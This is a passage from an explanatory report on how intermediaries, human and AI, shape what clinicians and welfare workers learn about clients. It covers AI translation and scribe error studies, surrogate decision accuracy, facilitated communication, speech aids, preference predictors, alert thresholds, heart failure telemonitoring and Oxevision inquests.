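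Both tests have weaknesses. The clinicians who rated LingualAI agreed only modestly with one another, and the researchers work at the university that developed it. *Stratified Results for Clinician and Patient Statements*, a supplement to the study, shows how far opinions differed. In one set of ratings for the patient's lines, the app averaged 1.2 out of 5 for overall quality, while the human interpreters averaged at least 4.2 in every set.

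In Feinberg's study, the second translation could have introduced errors of its own. The interpreters had taken a four-week course and none had national certification, so better-qualified interpreters might have widened the gap between interpreters and the app. But the Amharic interpreter made language errors in nine passages, compared with six for the app, so a human interpreter isn't automatically the safer choice.

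When a professional relies on an intermediary to learn how a client is doing, it is more important to relay the client's words accurately than the professional's. Feinberg's test covered only what doctors say to patients. Lopez Vera cites evidence that AI translation is considerably less accurate into English than out of it, particularly from non-European languages. If so, a welfare line that used AI to translate calls from Burmese speakers might do even worse than the table suggests. In Singh's test, the app fell short on meaning by 0.19 points for the patient's words and 0.06 for the clinician's, but neither shortfall was statistically significant.

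Singh and colleagues recommend the app for routine exchanges and for times when no interpreter is available, and a human interpreter for important decisions. American rules generally don't let hospitals rely on AI translation alone. That seems reasonable for Spanish. A Spanish speaker in pain at two in the morning is probably better off with the app than with nobody. The case for making software a Burmese speaker's only way to talk to a doctor is much weaker.

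### When an AI note-taker listens to an interpreter

Sometimes a message passes through two intermediaries. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, warns that a note-taker in a multilingual appointment may have to handle accented English, the patient's own language and an interpreter's translation, and that errors build up along the way.

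In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin (2026) tested whether AI note-takers reproduce an interpreter's mistakes. Her team wrote scripts for five medical appointments in English and Spanish and planted 20 interpreter errors, half in the patient's words and half in the clinician's. Three medical students acted out the scripts, and the team played the recordings to two AI note-takers. One product's notes reproduced 11 of the errors (55%) and the other's 12 (60%).

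The study included only 20 errors, so a different verdict on one would change a product's rate by five percentage points. It therefore can't show which product is better. It covers only one pair of languages, scripted speech and the versions available in August 2025. The researchers looked only at the finished notes, so when an error got through, they couldn't tell whether the software had failed to recognise the Spanish or had recognised it but used the interpreter's English instead.

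The interpreter's errors in relaying the patient's words reached the notes most often. One product copied eight of the ten and the other copied all ten. A child's itchy throat became a burning one in both notes, and "three months ago" became more than three months. A doctor who spoke no Spanish would have made the same mistakes, since she could rely only on the interpreter's English. But the software had a recording of the Spanish. In two cases, one product used it to recover something the interpreter had left out, including a child's wheezing. It put the wheezing in the note without mentioning that the interpreter had missed it. A note-taker that pointed out such mismatches during the appointment could be very useful.

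Of the ten errors in the clinician's words, only three reached one set of notes and two reached the other. When an error doesn't reach the notes, the record can hide a danger to the patient. In one script, the clinician recommended two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six hours. The patient would have gone home with instructions to take up to 12 tablets a day instead of eight, and anyone who checked the record would have found the correct dose. In another script, the interpreter left out a warning not to use a steroid cream for more than ten days. One of the notes included the warning, as though the patient had heard it.

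In the case that was hardest to classify, the clinician asked whether the patient had noticed any black stools or bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the red blood, and the patient said no. Both AI notes recorded that the patient had no black stools either.

The family friend in Massachusetts had done much the same thing by answering a question the mother never heard, but the friend could at least have admitted it if the doctor had asked. Here the interpreter hadn't answered for the patient, and the patient had answered truthfully. The false denial appeared only when the software paired the full English question with the patient's answer to a shorter Spanish one.

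Rabotin's team counted this as an interpreter error passed on by the software, because the interpreter's omission led to the false record. One could equally call it an insertion by the note-taker. The same problem arose when an interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well, and one note recorded "no other hearing problems". If these cases don't count as copied errors, the rates fall from 55% to 45% for one product and from 60% to 55% for the other, though the notes are equally wrong under either definition.

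A doctor who knew no Spanish might have asked about the black stools, heard "no", and written the same denial. Black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. If the patient came back a month later, pale and tired, a colleague would see in the record that somebody had already asked about them.

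## Answering on the client's behalf

The two note-takers answered for the patient about black stools, though nobody designed them to. Other systems answer for clients by design, and clients often welcome this. For example, someone who can move only her eyes may want a computer to finish her sentences. But an answer the system supplies can look to the professional exactly like the client's own.

Suppose that Jean, whose legs went from under her in the bathroom, later has a stroke and can hardly speak. An AI system could answer for her in several ways:

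| What the system does | What goes in | What comes out | How Jean could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes her sentence | A few letters that she picks out, perhaps with her eyes | A full sentence beginning with "I" | Reject it before the device speaks, if she can read it and has the energy |
| Fills in a form | Her medical and care records | Answers about medicines, allergies and falls | Read the form before anyone sends it |
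| Predicts what she would want | Her earlier statements, or the choices of people like her | "Would probably refuse a ventilator" | Hardly at all while she can't make the decision herself |
| Acts as her agent | Her instructions and records | A call or message to the surgery | Check what it sent, usually afterwards |

The form repeats any errors in the records, although it looks like the safest of these. The AI-drafted note of the social worker's visit recorded "No falls". If nobody corrected it, "No falls" would also appear on the form, and a nurse might reasonably think Jean had just been asked.

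### How well relatives do

If software doesn't answer for Jean, her son Martin probably will. In 2006 Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies of how well relatives and other surrogates predict a patient's choices. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, researchers described situations such as a coma after a major stroke and asked patients whether they would want a ventilator or other treatment. They separately asked each patient's surrogate to guess the answers.

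According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates' answers matched the patients' in 68% of 19,526 pairs. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference.

Later work has found broadly similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, gives a median of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. It includes two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates did better if they had discussed the patient's preferences or heard the patient talk about their values. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, a doctor would hear more definite answers that were no more reliable.

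Even a high percentage can mean very little. For *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, researchers asked 200 patients whether they would want tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict the answer:

| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient didn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicted yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicted no | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right in 192 of 200 cases (96%), but a stranger who always said "yes" would have been right in 195, because only five patients didn't want the drug. The surrogates identified one of those five.

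A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce. Here 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951, and:

κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was −0.02 for the question of whether to join one kind of clinical trial.

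Some of the error comes from relatives' own feelings. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Relatives may also have a different idea of what makes life worth living, so a daughter who says her mother "just wants more time" may be reporting her own preference. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 88% of patients gave priority to managing daily activities independently, compared with 65% of relatives. Living longer mattered to 37% of patients and 52% of relatives.

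### Facilitated communication

Relatives who guess at least know that they are guessing. In facilitated communication, the helpers sincerely believed that the words were the client's.

Rosemary Crossley first used facilitated communication in Australia in the 1970s and 1980s with teenagers who had cerebral palsy, according to *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*. Others took it up for autistic people who didn't speak. A facilitator held the client's hand, wrist or arm while the client pointed at letters or typed. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* explains that the facilitator was there to steady the movement and check impulsive typing, and that the original aim was to withdraw this support as the client improved. People who had never said a word seemed to type whole sentences and even long reports.

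Staff at the O.D. Heck Center in New York State became interested in facilitated communication (FC) in 1991 and set out to show that it worked. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a critics' website, describes their experiment. The staff chose 12 clients, nine of whom regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations with a facilitator's help. The clients looked at pictures of everyday objects and typed what they saw. Sometimes only the client saw a picture, and sometimes the facilitator also saw one, either the same picture or a different one.

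None of the 180 trials produced a clear, correct answer about a picture that only the client had seen. When the client and facilitator saw different pictures, the only pictures named correctly were the facilitator's, according to the abstract on a SUNY Cortland page.

Beforehand, the facilitators had told the clients that the study would prove the typed words were the clients' own, and had asked them to take part. All 12 agreed, by facilitated typing. The facilitators had probably consented on their behalf without knowing it. (The researchers had also asked parents, guardians or a committee.)

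Facilitated communication did serious harm. In 1992 a 16-year-old autistic girl appeared to type that her father and brother had sexually abused her. Lawyers asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist, to check whether the words were hers. He gave her and her facilitator a similar picture test, and she correctly named only objects that the facilitator had seen, as the Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026) recounts. A later systematic review, *Facilitated communication and authorship*, concluded that facilitators wrote the messages.

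### Why the helpers were wrong

In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow examine the puzzle of how someone could type a sentence without noticing. They separate how a facilitator's knowledge gets into the typing from why the facilitator credits it to somebody else.

For the first part, they asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. Some were very easy, such as whether a triangle has three sides. Random answers should be right half the time, but the students got 82% of the easy questions right, against 54% of the hard ones. The students had some idea this was happening but underestimated how much. So an instruction not to influence the client, which facilitators also received, may not keep their own knowledge out of the answers.

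In later experiments, students tried to sense another person's answers to questions, for instance from tiny movements of her fingers on a keyboard. She was working with the researchers and hadn't heard the questions, but the students still tended to answer correctly and often thought the answers were hers. Wegner and colleagues argue that people judge who did something partly by who could have done it. A facilitator who is convinced that the client can spell may therefore attribute her own answers to the client.

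People can credit a client with their own words even without years of devotion to that client. In *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, 40 students learned the method from a training video and then "facilitated" a woman who was only pretending to be disabled. All 40 gave her at least some of the credit for what they typed, and 89% typed information the researchers had given them, most of which she didn't know.

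### What defenders reply

In newer methods, such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper holds up a letter board and the client points to letters without being touched. Supporters say the old results therefore don't apply, and that picture tests are unfair to anxious people with such unusual experience of communication.

Their best evidence is an eye-tracking study of nine autistic letter-board users. Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* reports that the users pointed to about one letter a second, rarely misspelled words and usually began looking at the next letter about half a second after pointing to the last. The researchers think this is too fast and accurate for someone waiting for a cue to each letter.

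That is a reasonable argument against letter-by-letter cueing. It is weaker evidence about who composed the sentence, because the users in the study didn't have to supply anything the helper didn't know. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* is also weaker evidence about this, since a helper could fall into a different style with each client. Jaswal Lab accepts that a helper can influence a letter-board user, and recommends gradually reducing the helper's involvement.

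Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, looked for controlled tests of the newer methods and found none that met their criteria. They want services to stop using the methods until such tests show them to be valid. In The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, Vikram Jaswal, who led the eye-tracking work, said the criteria were too narrow. David Amaral, an autism researcher who thinks some autistic people may benefit from the methods, nevertheless called the picture test "a very reasonable strategy".

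It is harmful both to dismiss spelling that is the client's own and to accept spelling that isn't. Soma Mukhopadhyay, who devised the Rapid Prompting Method, taught her autistic son Tito, and he later wrote and typed without help. If everyone had dismissed his early spelling, he might never have got that far. But she also told the New York Times that only about 15 of the thousands of people she has worked with can now write or type alone. According to the Oman Observer, the Cambridge neuroscientist Alexandra Woolgar is running blinded tests, which may show how many others are spelling their own thoughts.

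Asking the clients doesn't settle the question. KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* reports that Elizabeth Bonker, a 28-year-old member of the US government's autism panel, regards such tests as disrespectful. That may well be her view, but her mother was holding the keyboard on which she typed her answers.

### Could only the client have known it?

The picture test is one version of a more general question that the autism researcher Bernard Rimland raised in Education Week (1992). Can the child correctly report things the facilitator doesn't know, such as what the child did at the weekend? If so, at least some of the message must come from the child. If not, the child may still have plenty to say but isn't communicating it through the facilitator.

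For an AI system, "things the facilitator doesn't know" means anything that isn't in its training data, the client's records or the conversation so far. A form filled in from records always fails the test, because the system already had the answers. Records are an acceptable source for Jean's date of birth, but not for how she slept.

Researchers can also test software in a way they couldn't test a human facilitator, by running the same model with the client's input removed or swapped for someone else's and checking whether the output changes. If a device suggests "I'm fine, thank you" no matter what Jean enters, the professional learns little when Jean accepts the suggestion.

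### Speech aids that finish sentences

People who can't speak have good reason to want this kind of help. They typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute on a speech aid, compared with 125 to 185 for people who speak, according to *I, Robot?* (2025). At 15 words a minute, a patient could compose at most 150 words in a ten-minute appointment, which most people could say in about a minute.

*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes SpeakFaster, which turns the first letters of words into full sentences. Two people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, tried it with keyboards they controlled with their eyes. They entered text 29% to 60% faster than with ordinary word suggestions. A 60% gain would take someone from 18 words a minute to only about 29, but SpeakFaster also saves a lot of tiring eye movements.

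Short inputs are ambiguous. Jean might enter "iwtgh" for "I want to get help", and the model might offer "I want to go home". She could add letters until the right sentence appeared, but she might accept the wrong one because she was exhausted or because it was close enough to what she felt. A nurse would also expect to hear "I want to go home" from an 82-year-old in hospital.

*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) cites research in which people who use speech aids, and professionals who work with them, feared that AI would make users sound alike and blur the line between users' words and the system's. They also worried about privacy, because some systems would monitor the user's surroundings to make better guesses.

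But users will give up some control for speed. In another study the paper cites, they did so to make a joke in time. That seems sensible for a joke, which depends on timing. It makes less sense for telling a doctor where it hurts, and a device could offer different settings for the two.

*I, Robot?* explores a system trained on one user's past conversations so that its suggestions sound more like them. This could ease the worry that everyone will sound alike. It might also make mistakes harder to catch, since a listener who knows Jean would be less suspicious of a wrong sentence in her usual style.

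Most users of such aids could easily pass a picture test. If only Jean sees a picture of a walrus and she spells "walrus", the word came from her. But that doesn't show that she chose every word of a later sentence about her treatment. A speech aid could record which letters the user entered. A doctor about to act on "I don't want the operation" could then see whether Jean had spelled out "don't" or the model had supplied it.

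ASHA's *Comments on the IACC Strategic Plan, 2026–2028* (2026) calls for clear verification that any communication support used in medical decisions reflects the person's own intent. ASHA, the American professional body for speech and hearing specialists, was mainly concerned with human facilitators, but the same rule would suit AI speech aids, at least for consent, refusal of treatment and reports of pain. Such checks would be intrusive in ordinary conversation, and few speaking people would tolerate them.

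### Predicting what a client would choose

When a client can't communicate a decision at all, there is no message to verify. A *patient preference predictor* is an algorithm that estimates what such a person would have chosen. The argument for using one is that relatives often misjudge what the patient would want and find the responsibility distressing.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a tool that predicts what a patient would want. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not what the patient would have wanted. Earlier research had found strong support for the idea among patients.

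Some interviewees feared that hospitals would use a predictor to refuse expensive care, or that it would be biased against minority groups. Many thought surrogates should decide how to make the decision, whatever the patient would have preferred. This view would weaken the main argument for the predictor, since a more accurate prediction won't help a patient whose relatives feel free to ignore it.

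Enthusiasm for the idea also isn't evidence that a predictor would be right. The stroke study suggests that a fair test would be demanding. An algorithm that predicted "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time, more often than the relatives, but wrong about all five patients who didn't want the drug. A useful predictor would have to identify such patients. They made up one patient in 40, so a test would need about 4,000 patients to include 100 of them.

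The way researchers measure accuracy is also a problem. They compare predictions with what people say they would want in an imagined future, because nobody can ask them once they have lost the ability to decide. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review were about treatment to save or prolong life, so a predictor that did well on them might still be bad at predicting whether Jean would accept a carer in the mornings.

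A predictor also can't draw on information that only the client had. If Jean had visited a friend on a ventilator last month and changed her mind about ventilators, the prediction would reflect the change only if she had told someone or written it down. A relative might at least remember that she came home upset.

So a predictor seems most defensible as a second opinion, clearly labelled as a prediction, for a relative who wants one. Using a predictor will be more tempting when a client has no relatives, but then nobody is left who knows her well enough to notice when a prediction doesn't sound like her.

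### Messages in the patient's name

Relatives already write to clinics through patients' online accounts. If Martin logs in as Jean and types "I'm managing fine on the new tablets", the nurse will probably think Jean wrote it. When a family friend interprets and answers for a patient, the doctor can at least see who is talking.

*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, 2026) describes software meant to identify who wrote a message sent from a patient's account. Gleason's team gave a language model messages from a set of 6,941, which were chosen for their relevance to dementia and came from the accounts of 497 patients. The model labelled the author as the patient, a care partner or ambiguous, and gave reasons, such as a third-person reference to the patient. It sometimes labelled the author as a care partner when the patient had only mentioned a spouse.

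Gleason gives no accuracy figures because the study tested only whether the system worked from end to end. Given the clues the model uses, it would probably do worst when a relative writes as "I", which is also when a nurse most needs the warning. Giving relatives their own logins would be simpler and more reliable, provided they used them.

People find it no easier to identify a machine's writing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In two of the studies, people correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written a reply 59% and about 65% of the time. In a third, patients couldn't tell for 76% of the messages. These replies went from clinics to patients, but there is no obvious reason staff would be better at spotting a message that an AI system wrote for a patient.

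An AI system can help a client's relative without impersonating anyone. In *Generative AI as Third Agent*, Campos (2025) describes caring for his elderly father, who had a severe itchy rash and faced a wait of months to see a dermatologist. With permission, he downloaded his father's records and gave them to several chatbots along with photographs. The chatbots suggested a link between the rash and his father's kidney disease. Campos checked their advice online and by email with medical professionals, and had it translated into Portuguese so that his father could take part in the decision. The rash improved greatly within ten days. This is only one family, with an unusually capable carer, but the father could see the plan and object to it.

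When an agent contacts the clinic by itself, the client has fewer chances to object. *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, expects patients' agents to start booking appointments. He thinks health systems must either block these agents or build their own. Blocking them would be hard on people who can't manage the phone. An agent could, for example, have made the call for the stroke patient in South Yorkshire whom Emma couldn't understand.

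Booking an appointment is fairly safe because the patient will soon notice a wrong date. The risk grows when the clinic asks about symptoms. If Jean's agent rang a clinic that used an AI receptionist, the two systems could complete the call without a person hearing it. The receptionist might ask whether Jean had fallen recently. The agent could put the question to her and wait while she spelled out an answer, or it could search her records and find "No falls".

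## Deciding what reaches the professional: alerts and remote monitoring

Suppose Jean's agent does ask her about falls, and she says her legs gave way again this morning. The clinic's software can alert a nurse, or it can file the answer in Jean's record, where the nurse may not see it until the next appointment. The alert threshold determines which happens. If it is low, the nurse will hear about Jean, but also about people who simply tripped. Raising it would reduce the number of alerts, but the nurse may then not be alerted about Jean.

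Two measures describe how well an alert works. *Sensitivity* is the percentage of clients in trouble for whom the system raises an alert, and *specificity* is the percentage of clients not in trouble for whom it doesn't. Lowering the alert threshold usually raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Improving both at once requires better software or better information about the clients.

A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real. That depends partly on how many clients are in trouble. When very few are, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alerts than real ones.

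### A thousand clients

Suppose an AI system phones 1,000 clients in a week, and 20 of them are in some kind of trouble. A client in trouble has to mention the problem, the speech recogniser has to get it right, and the record has to keep it. Only then can the alert software act on it. Say that each of these earlier stages works 90% of the time, and that the software raises an alert for 80% of the problems that reach it:

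| Stage | Success rate | Clients in trouble who get this far |
|---|---|---|
| The system phones the client | – | 20 |
| The client mentions the problem | 90% | 18 |
| The system hears it correctly | 90% | 16.2 |
| The record keeps it | 90% | 14.6 |
| The software raises an alert | 80% | 11.7 |

The service finds 58% of the 20, or about 12. A supplier who tested only the alert software, on complete and accurate records, could truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 80%.

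The other 980 clients are fine, but if the software has a specificity of 95%, it raises a false alarm for 5% of them, which makes 49 false alerts. Staff then get about 61 alerts in total, and four in five are false.

Even perfect alert software would find only 14 or 15 clients, because information about the other problems never reaches it.

A lower threshold might take less staff time than expected. Suppose it raised the software's sensitivity to 95% and its false alarm rate to 15%. Each week, the service would find about two more clients in trouble and get 98 more false alerts. If staff could settle each of those alerts with a five-minute call, the extra work would take about eight hours, which many services would think worthwhile. The effect of a total of 147 false alerts a week on the attention of the person reading them is harder to estimate.

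Weekly calls give the system more than one chance. If misses were independent from week to week, the service would find about 93% of the 20 within three weeks (1 − 0.42³ ≈ 0.93), provided their problems could wait that long. But many misses have causes that persist. If a client answers every question in a word or two, or the recogniser can't handle her speech, the system will probably miss her again next week.

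### Too many alerts

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency of people who get many false or trivial alerts to respond more slowly or stop responding. A service therefore can't judge an alert threshold by the software alone, because an extra alert may lead staff to one client who needs help but make them slower to help another.

Small studies can't show much about how well alerts work. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* describes a Korean smart-speaker programme in which clients could say "Help me" to reach a control centre at any hour. The 100 participants triggered the alert three times in six months, each time because the speaker misinterpreted what somebody said. That is too few false alarms to exhaust anyone, but the study also recorded no real emergency, so it can't show whether the speaker would have caught one. The researchers had also excluded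 59 people with cognitive impairment and 128 with hearing loss, a third of the 556 they considered, although a welfare service would particularly want to reach these people.

Cardiac clinics have the opposite problem, because pacemakers and similar implants send them more data than staff can easily read. The review *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes software that combined pacemaker alerts with patients' medical histories and cut the notification workload by 84%. A newer system sorts transmissions into "safe", "caution" and "critical".

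This filtering adds another stage at which a real problem can be missed. In the example of 1,000 clients, an 84% cut would leave about ten of the 61 alerts. Twelve of the 61 were real, so even an ideal filter would discard alerts for two clients in trouble. Pacemaker alerts probably include far more repeats and trivia, so the cut may have been quite safe there. A clinic could check by having someone read a sample of the discarded alerts.

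### Two heart failure trials

The best evidence on whether remote monitoring keeps people alive comes from patients with heart failure. Their hearts pump too weakly, fluid builds up in the body, and sudden weight gain can be an early warning sign. Two large trials of home monitoring for such signs had different results.

In Tele-HF, patients called an automated telephone line every day. They answered questions about their symptoms and entered their weight on the keypad, according to *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure*. Clinicians reviewed the answers as they would any other information from routine care.

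TIM-HF2 gave patients devices that sent readings to a telemedical centre staffed day and night by doctors and nurses. *Impact of telemedical management on hospitalization and mortality in heart failure patients* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff checked every patient's readings every day. The centre's doctors could change a prescription or start a hospital admission themselves. A nurse rang each patient monthly, and patients had a mobile phone for reaching the centre in an emergency.

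| | Tele-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Germany |
| Patients | 1,653, with a median age of 61 | 1,538, with an average age of about 70 |
| Last hospital stay for heart failure | Recent | Within the past year |
| Daily information | Weight and symptoms | Weight, blood pressure, heart rhythm, oxygen level and a self-rating of health |
| Follow-up | 6 months | 12 months |
| Main outcome | Readmission or death | Days lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays |
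| Result with monitoring | 52.3% | 17.8 days |
| Result with usual care | 51.5% | 24.2 days |

The difference between the two groups in Tele-HF could easily be due to chance, and they died at almost the same rate, according to the figures in *Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure*. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) reports that TIM-HF2 had 7.9 deaths per 100 patient-years with monitoring and 11.3 without. That is a reduction of about 30%, with a margin of error from 4% to 50%.

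Koehler and colleagues largely give the credit to the doctors on duty at night. They point out that in several unsuccessful trials, staff dealt with alerts only in working hours, or nurses told patients to contact their own doctor. A patient whose weight jumped on a Friday evening might then have waited until Monday for a change of tablets.

But staffing can't be the whole explanation. An earlier German trial, TIM-HF, also had a centre with specialists on duty around the clock, but it didn't reduce deaths. Its researchers then identified which kind of patient seemed to have benefited, and used that to decide whom to recruit for TIM-HF2. TIM-HF2 excluded people with major depression, so it is a weaker guide to how isolated clients in poor mental health would fare.

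Even in TIM-HF2, the benefit seems to have gone mainly to patients who also had diabetes. Among them, 25 of the 348 with monitoring died, compared with 49 of the 359 without it. Patients without diabetes showed no significant difference. The researchers made this comparison after the trial ended and advise caution, but it suggests that the same doctors at the same centre helped some patients much more than others.

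The Tele-HF patients also differed in their background treatment, which *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients* describes as relatively low, with only a third taking one of the main types of heart failure drug. They also used the telephone line less as the months passed. They couldn't skip questions, but the system usually asked for their weight last, so an impatient patient could hang up before giving the most important number.

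Collecting more data doesn't always improve outcomes. *Digital Health Technologies for Post-Discharge Care after Heart Failure Hospitalisation* describes BEAT-HF, a trial in which monitoring blood pressure, heart rate, weight and symptoms did not reduce readmissions. The review also cites evidence that patients who kept up with monitoring did better. Monitoring may work when people use it, or people well enough to weigh themselves every morning may have been going to do better anyway.

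Telephone calls from a person have sometimes helped without any devices. *The role of non-invasive devices for the telemonitoring of heart failure patients* reports that regular calls reduced hospital admissions for heart failure in the DIAL trial of 1,518 patients. Spethmann and colleagues describe a German trial in which nurses phoned patients to go over readings the patients had taken themselves. The trial missed its main target, a combined measure of deaths and readmissions, but fewer patients died.

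Automated calls can also work, despite Tele-HF's failure. *Addressing the Symptom Management Gap in Patients With Cancer and Heart Failure* describes a trial in which people recovering from lung cancer surgery reported their symptoms to an automated telephone system. Reports of symptoms severe enough to cross the trial's threshold fell by 19%, against 8% in the comparison group.

Monitoring seems to help when somebody can act on it quickly and the patient has a problem that quick action can fix. It also has to continue. *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure* notes that a year after TIM-HF2's service stopped, researchers could no longer find its benefit.

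TIM-HF2 tested a more expensive service than most suppliers of AI monitoring sell. Its software helped staff decide what to look at, but staff still reviewed everyone's readings daily. A service in which staff see only the clients who cross a threshold would need its own trial, even if its supplier cites TIM-HF2.

Trials of AI monitoring are at an early stage. *Artificial intelligence-based remote monitoring for chronic heart failure* (Ciccarelli, Bramanti and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of SMART-CARE, which will follow 300 patients at three Italian hospitals, some of them with wearable devices and AI analysis. Because the study is observational, if the patients with devices are hospitalized less, it will be hard to tell whether the AI helped or whether those patients were healthier or more motivated to begin with.

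### A safety net on mental health wards

TIM-HF2 added staff along with its devices, but on some English mental health wards, staff used a monitoring system instead of the in-person checks they were supposed to make.

Oxevision is an infrared camera system that can measure a patient's pulse and breathing from the corner of a bedroom. It sends alerts to staff and can show them up to 15 seconds of video. About half of England's mental health trusts (the NHS organisations that run psychiatric wards) have used it. It appeals because a nurse can check on a patient at night without opening the door, which may wake them.

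When North East London NHS Foundation Trust first installed Oxevision, it told staff that the system was a "safety net" between their required observations and did not replace those observations, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence*. The inquiry is looking into at least 2,000 deaths among mental health patients in Essex between 2000 and 2023.

Several inquests have heard that things went differently in practice. Morgan-Rose Hart had just turned 18 when she died in July 2022 after staff found her unresponsive in a unit in Essex. According to the coroner's report, recounted in Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?*, Oxevision had raised a red alert because she had been in the bathroom longer than expected. Staff should then have checked on her in person, but someone reset the alert and nobody saw her for 50 minutes. The coroner was concerned that some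 staff may have been using the system instead of face-to-face observations. The jury found that neglect had contributed to her death.

Hart's case would look like a success in a test of the alert software, because it detected what its designers wanted it to detect. The ward's paperwork wouldn't necessarily have shown the failure either, because the coroner's report also described falsified observation records.

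Michael Nolan, 63, died at a hospital in Basildon two days before Hart. Jurors at his inquest heard that staff had used Oxevision in place of physical observations, and they found the staff's training on it inadequate.

Elise Sebastian, 16, died in April 2021 at a unit in Colchester where she should have had one-to-one care. Her inquest heard that the alert system linked to her bedroom was muted and that staff left her alone for 28 minutes, according to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*.

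A fourth case occurred at a London hospital in 2023. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, said that staff had relied on Oxevision while it was switched off. The trust dismissed three people.

These cases don't show that Oxevision made deaths more likely overall. Staff missed observations and falsified records before bedrooms had cameras, and inquests cover only patients who died. But a muted alert is particularly dangerous when people trust the system, because on a screen it looks the same as a safe patient. Nurses who know they have no camera have more reason to check on the patient in person.

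The manufacturer, LIO (formerly Oxehealth), says the system has played a critical part in preventing harm. Its representative, Laura Cozens, told the inquiry of 1,774 incidents in which it had helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm. She accepted that it may not suit everyone. The company's founder, Lionel Tarassenko, told Democracy for Sale there was no evidence that "appropriate use" of Oxevision had contributed to any death.

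Alerts may well have saved the lives of some of those 1,774 patients, but the figure doesn't show how many incidents the system missed or how many the staff would have discovered anyway. Tarassenko's statement is also narrower than it sounds. The inquests were about inappropriate use, and a hospital choosing a system needs to know how staff will use it when they are tired.

Independent research is scarce. A National Institute for Health and Care Research review of nine Oxevision studies found that eight had conflicts of interest connected to the company. The review also found insufficient evidence that surveillance technology on mental health wards achieved aims such as improving safety. Tarassenko replied that clinicians had kept editorial control of the studies, which reported less self-harm and better sleep.

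Patients' reactions to monitoring matter for safety as well as privacy. One former patient told Democracy for Sale that the camera above her bed left her too frightened to sleep properly. Sophie Alderman, who died in 2022, had complained about the camera in her room and believed the government had hacked into it. Her family says the system harmed her mental health. A person who feels watched may also be less willing to tell a nurse how she is.

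North East London reviewed its use of Oxevision in July 2025, when it was considering a new four-year contract. The review found too little evidence that the system achieved its purpose, doubts about whether patients' consent was always informed and free, and significant safety concerns. It recommended removing Oxevision from all bedrooms immediately and from seclusion rooms in stages. The trust has stopped using it on most wards, but in January 2026 another internal paper recommended keeping it in seclusion rooms and in the rooms where police bring people in a mental health crisis. It is still on by default in those rooms.

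Other trusts have decided differently. Oxford Health was due to have Oxevision in 25 of its 26 mental health wards by June 2026, and it normally switches the camera on only if the patient agrees. Its own analysis found that staff and patients were generally positive, although the loss of some clinical computer systems limited what it could measure. East London uses Oxevision only in seclusion areas and still warns against letting it replace in-person observation.

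The case for the camera is probably strongest in seclusion, where going in to take a patient's pulse can be dangerous for both patient and staff. It is weaker in an ordinary bedroom, where a nurse can usually knock and ask how the patient is.

### What CareCall's operators could do

Oxevision's alerts went to people who could walk down the corridor to check on the patient. CareCall's alerts in Seoul went to part-time workers who dealt with clients by telephone and often had no power to provide what a client needed.

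In *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023) observed workshops with 14 users of the Korean welfare-call system and interviewed five other users, five operators and ten developers. The users were mostly men in their fifties and sixties who lived alone on low incomes.

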